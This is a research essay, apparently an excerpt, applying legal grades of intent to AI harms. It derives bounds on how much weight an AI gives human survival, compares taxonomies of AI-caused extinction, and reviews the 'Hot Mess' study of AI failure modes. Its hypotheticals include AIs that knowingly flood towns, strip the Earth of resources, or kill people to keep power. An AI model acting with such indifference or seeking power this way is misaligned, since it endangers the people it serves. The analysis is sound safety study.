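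Frank's question also suits AI better than the other wording German courts use. Puppe (2006), in *Begriffskonzeptionen des dolus eventualis*, points out that phrases such as "accepting" a result or "resigning oneself" to it presuppose that the person minds. A completely indifferent person has nothing to resign himself to, yet no court would acquit him for that reason, so the words cannot have their ordinary meaning. Asking what an AI would have done if it had been certain of the result avoids this problem, because the question doesn't require the AI to have feelings about it.

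### The same grade with different answers

Apart from knowledge, each grade includes agents from both columns of the table.

| Grade | Would have kept the gates shut if sure of the flood | Would have opened them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody, because the agent was sure and opened them | Every agent with this grade |
| Recklessness | An AI that gives the deaths real weight but accepts a 5% risk | An AI that gives the deaths no weight |
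| Negligence | A caring AI that forgot to check | An indifferent AI that never checks |
| Blameless accident | A caring AI whose water drains through an unknown cave into a village | An indifferent AI with the same bad luck |

Even an AI that knows it will cause harm may not be indifferent to it. An AI that drowns 200 people to keep the power on for hospitals that would otherwise lose 400 patients is practically certain that the 200 will die, but it may still value all of their lives highly. What an agent's conduct reveals about its values depends on both how likely it thought the harm was and what it would have lost by avoiding it.

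### What going ahead reveals about an agent's values

Suppose an agent can either go ahead with its plan or give up an amount *c* to prevent a harm that it otherwise expects with probability *p*. Let *w*, the weight it gives the harm, be the most it would give up to avoid the harm if the harm were certain. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *w*, and taking the precaution loses *c*. If the agent chooses the option it considers better, it goes ahead only if *p* × *w* is less than *c*, which means *w* is less than *c*/*p*.

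Suppose *c* is one billionth of everything an AI hopes to gain, which is above Greenblatt's estimate, for Redwood Research, of what an AI would give up by sparing people. The bound for an AI that expands its industry without protecting people is then as follows.

| Believed chance that people die | Likely grade | The AI gives human survival a weight below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Knowledge | One billionth |
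| 30% | Recklessness | About three billionths |
| 1% | Recklessness | One ten-millionth |
| One in a million | Recklessness, if the risk is unjustifiable | One thousandth |
| Zero | Negligence or blameless accident | No bound |

The AI that knew it would cause the harm must be almost completely indifferent to human survival. The AI that ran a one-in-a-million risk might give human survival a weight of nearly a thousandth. Greenblatt treats a weight above a thousandth as a large amount of motivation, probably enough to overcome most obstacles to keeping people alive. An AI that thought there was no danger could have given human survival any weight, including one greater than everything else it values.

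The Federal Court of Justice was similarly cautious about a man who had unprotected sex although he knew he could pass on HIV. The risk of infection was estimated at the time to be relatively low but still significant. The judges held that he had intended dangerous bodily harm but not death, because people have a natural inhibition against killing and he would not have overcome it. The low risk gives their conclusion some support, since a person who accepts a small risk of causing death may be far from accepting a certain death.

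Recklessness can still be better evidence of indifference than knowledge, because *c* matters as much as *p*. In the dam example, saving the turbines is worth 10 units to the AI. If it opens the gates when it is sure the town will flood, its weight on the flood must be less than 10. If it opens them at a 5% risk, the bound is 10 / 0.05 = 200. But suppose the AI knows of the 5% risk and knows that it could clear the town in time by sounding a siren, at a loss of only 0.1 units. If it doesn't sound the siren, the bound falls to 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. This is stronger evidence of indifference than knowingly flooding the town with no such easy alternative. Testers who want to measure indifference should therefore offer a system ways to avoid a harm it thinks likely while giving up very little.

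The same reasoning applies to an AI that decides not to check. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a deadly flood at 0.5%, and could find out for certain by reading a map and a forecast, at a loss of 0.001 units. If it opens the gates without checking, it expects to lose 0.005 × *w*. If it checks and gives up the turbines only when people would die, it expects to lose 0.001 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.051. Skipping the check is better only if *w* is less than 0.051 / 0.005, or 10.2. That is almost the same as the bound of 10 for an AI that floods the town knowingly. An agent that considers an easy check and declines it thus reveals nearly as much about *w* as one that knows, which is a good reason to treat wilful blindness severely. An agent that never thought of checking reveals nothing about *w*, because it made no such choice.

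### When the bound fails

The derivation assumes that the agent consistently does what it expects to be best. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have a slight wish to keep people alive but never act on it. Such an AI would look exactly like a completely indifferent one.

The loss must also be measured as the agent sees it, and it can be much more than a billionth. An AI so impatient that it counts a month's delay as losing nearly 1% of everything could give human survival a weight of 0.8% and still knowingly let everyone die. An AI racing rivals could lose even more by pausing.

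A refusal to take a precaution also shows little if the precaution would have made little difference. If it lowers the chance of harm only from *p* to *q*, the bound on the weight is *c*/(*p* − *q*). Suppose several AIs are stripping the Earth, and one of them could reduce the chance of human extinction from 100% to 99% by withdrawing. Even at a cost of one billionth, its refusal shows only that the weight is below one ten-millionth.

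The bound doesn't hold when the harm helps the agent. An AI that expects killing everyone to raise its chance of keeping power by one percentage point could give human survival a weight of almost 1% and still do it. The harm is then instrumental and the grade is purpose, so an investigator has to rule out such a motive before treating a large death toll as evidence of indifference.

Finally, some agents follow rules instead of weighing every harm against every benefit. Many people ignore risks below some level but would refuse almost any payment to kill somebody for certain. Suppose an AI with such a rule takes a 0.5% risk of killing someone to save a billionth of its resources. The formula puts the weight it gives that death below two ten-millionths of its resources, although it would give up far more than that to avoid a certain death. Bounds from small risks are therefore the least reliable,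 and a tester should check them by raising the probability.

### Where published taxonomies put accepted side effects

AI researchers have not agreed on which threat model covers side effects that an agent foresees and accepts, which suggests that foreseeing a harm does not settle which threat model applies.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether the deaths are intended and, if so, whether by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In its example of unintended deaths, robots acquire legal rights and become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, food runs short, and most people starve. The paper classes this as unintentional because nobody aims to kill humanity, though many accept the harm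 as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. An indifferent superintelligence that was sure its factories would starve everyone would apparently go into the same category as one that did not foresee this.

The taxonomy is stricter when somebody means to kill only a few people and nearly everyone dies. By analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, it counts all those deaths as intentional. Suppose two men each put a bomb on an aircraft with a hundred other people aboard. One wants the insurance money and the other wants to kill a single passenger. Both are equally sure that the hundred will die, but by this rule only the second man kills them intentionally. The rule may be a fair way to decide who started a catastrophe, which is the taxonomy's purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether better prediction would have prevented one.

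Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Most of their types depend on the intentions of the technology's creators. Another type covers harm for which no particular institution is mainly responsible. Its main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. The example fits whether or not the companies' software predicts that people will die, because the taxonomy concerns the people who let the web spread. Regulators may need that focus, but they would still have to find out what the software predicts and values before deciding how to change it.

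Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety takes the opposite approach from Critch and Tsimerman. It separates misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knew, so an accepted side effect falls in the same category as deliberate killing. Gao's list puts accepted side effects in their own category.

| Taxonomy | An AI is sure its factories will starve people and builds them | An AI builds the factories without realising |
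|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Critch and Russell | Depends on the people behind the AI | Depends on the people behind the AI |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Mistake, unless the AI could in principle have predicted the deaths |
| Gao | Realised but disregarded | Negligent or unforeseeable |

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) criticises a more familiar division, which calls a disaster misuse if people wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it, and accident if it came from an error. An indifferent AI fits badly, since it doesn't want the deaths and hasn't made an error. In Grace's example, Bob buys an AI to plan his business strategy, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. They eventually devote the whole universe to keeping 21st-century businesses thriving. Bob's choice looks like misuse,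 the AI's values look misaligned, and the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have made an error.

Grading each party separately makes the case less puzzling. The AI takes the resources purposely, and the legislators may be negligent. Bob is knowing or reckless about the loss of the future, depending on how sure he is of it. Grace also infers that Bob preferred his thriving business to a long human future, but his purchase alone doesn't show this. Suppose the AI is worth $100,000 to him and, because thousands of other firms are also buying one, his purchase raises the chance of disaster by only one in a billion. By the *c*/*p* bound, he values avoiding the disaster at less than $100 trillion, which rules out very little. Many buyers could together destroy the future in this way even if each cared a good deal about it.

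### Whether errors become more goal-directed

Which threat model deserves more attention depends partly on how AI systems fail as they improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by consistently heading for the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias (how far the average answer is from the correct one) and variance (how much the answers scatter).

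A unit test is a small automatic check on a piece of code. If a model's code fails the test in a fraction *q* of attempts, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which add up to a total error of *q*. A model that fails 27 times out of 30 has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so inconsistency accounts for 10% of its error. For a model that fails three times out of 30, the figures are 0.01 and 0.09, and inconsistency accounts for 90%.

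The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from inconsistency. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, less consistent on the hardest. The team also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistent error (variance), as though they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The team expects future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

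That would make capability failure the more urgent threat model, but critics doubt that the results support this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is inconsistency, yet RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals against human interests. In the comments on that post, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another apologised for the study's hastily written blog post, which the team then revised, but defended the experiments. This researcher argued that a model with those figures would be safer because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time.

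*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. The Anthropic team tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. But a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does, so the pattern may come from the questions and not from the models.

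For indifference, a more basic problem is that a consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. The caring AI with the old map floods the valley in all 30 attempts, so its error is pure bias, yet a new map would fix it. RobertM similarly distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias in what a model is inclined to do. The measure therefore does not distinguish the two columns of the table. It may still suggest remedies for unreliable systems. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. But averaging would not help once an AI had opened the gates, because it could not undo the flood.

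Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They think their tasks contained little of the second kind, but they worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. For example, a dam AI rewarded only for electricity will misjudge fewer storms as it improves, and it will more reliably open the gates whenever that saves the turbines, whether or not there are people downstream.
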